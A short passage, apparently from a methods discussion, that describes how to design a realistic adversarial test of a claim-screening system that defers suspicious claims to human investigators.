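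A realistic test of a system that defers claims to investigators would let the attacker change only the fields a real applicant controls, limit the number of attempts, and show the attacker only the decision and how long it took. Real investigators would then review the altered claims with the records and time they normally have.
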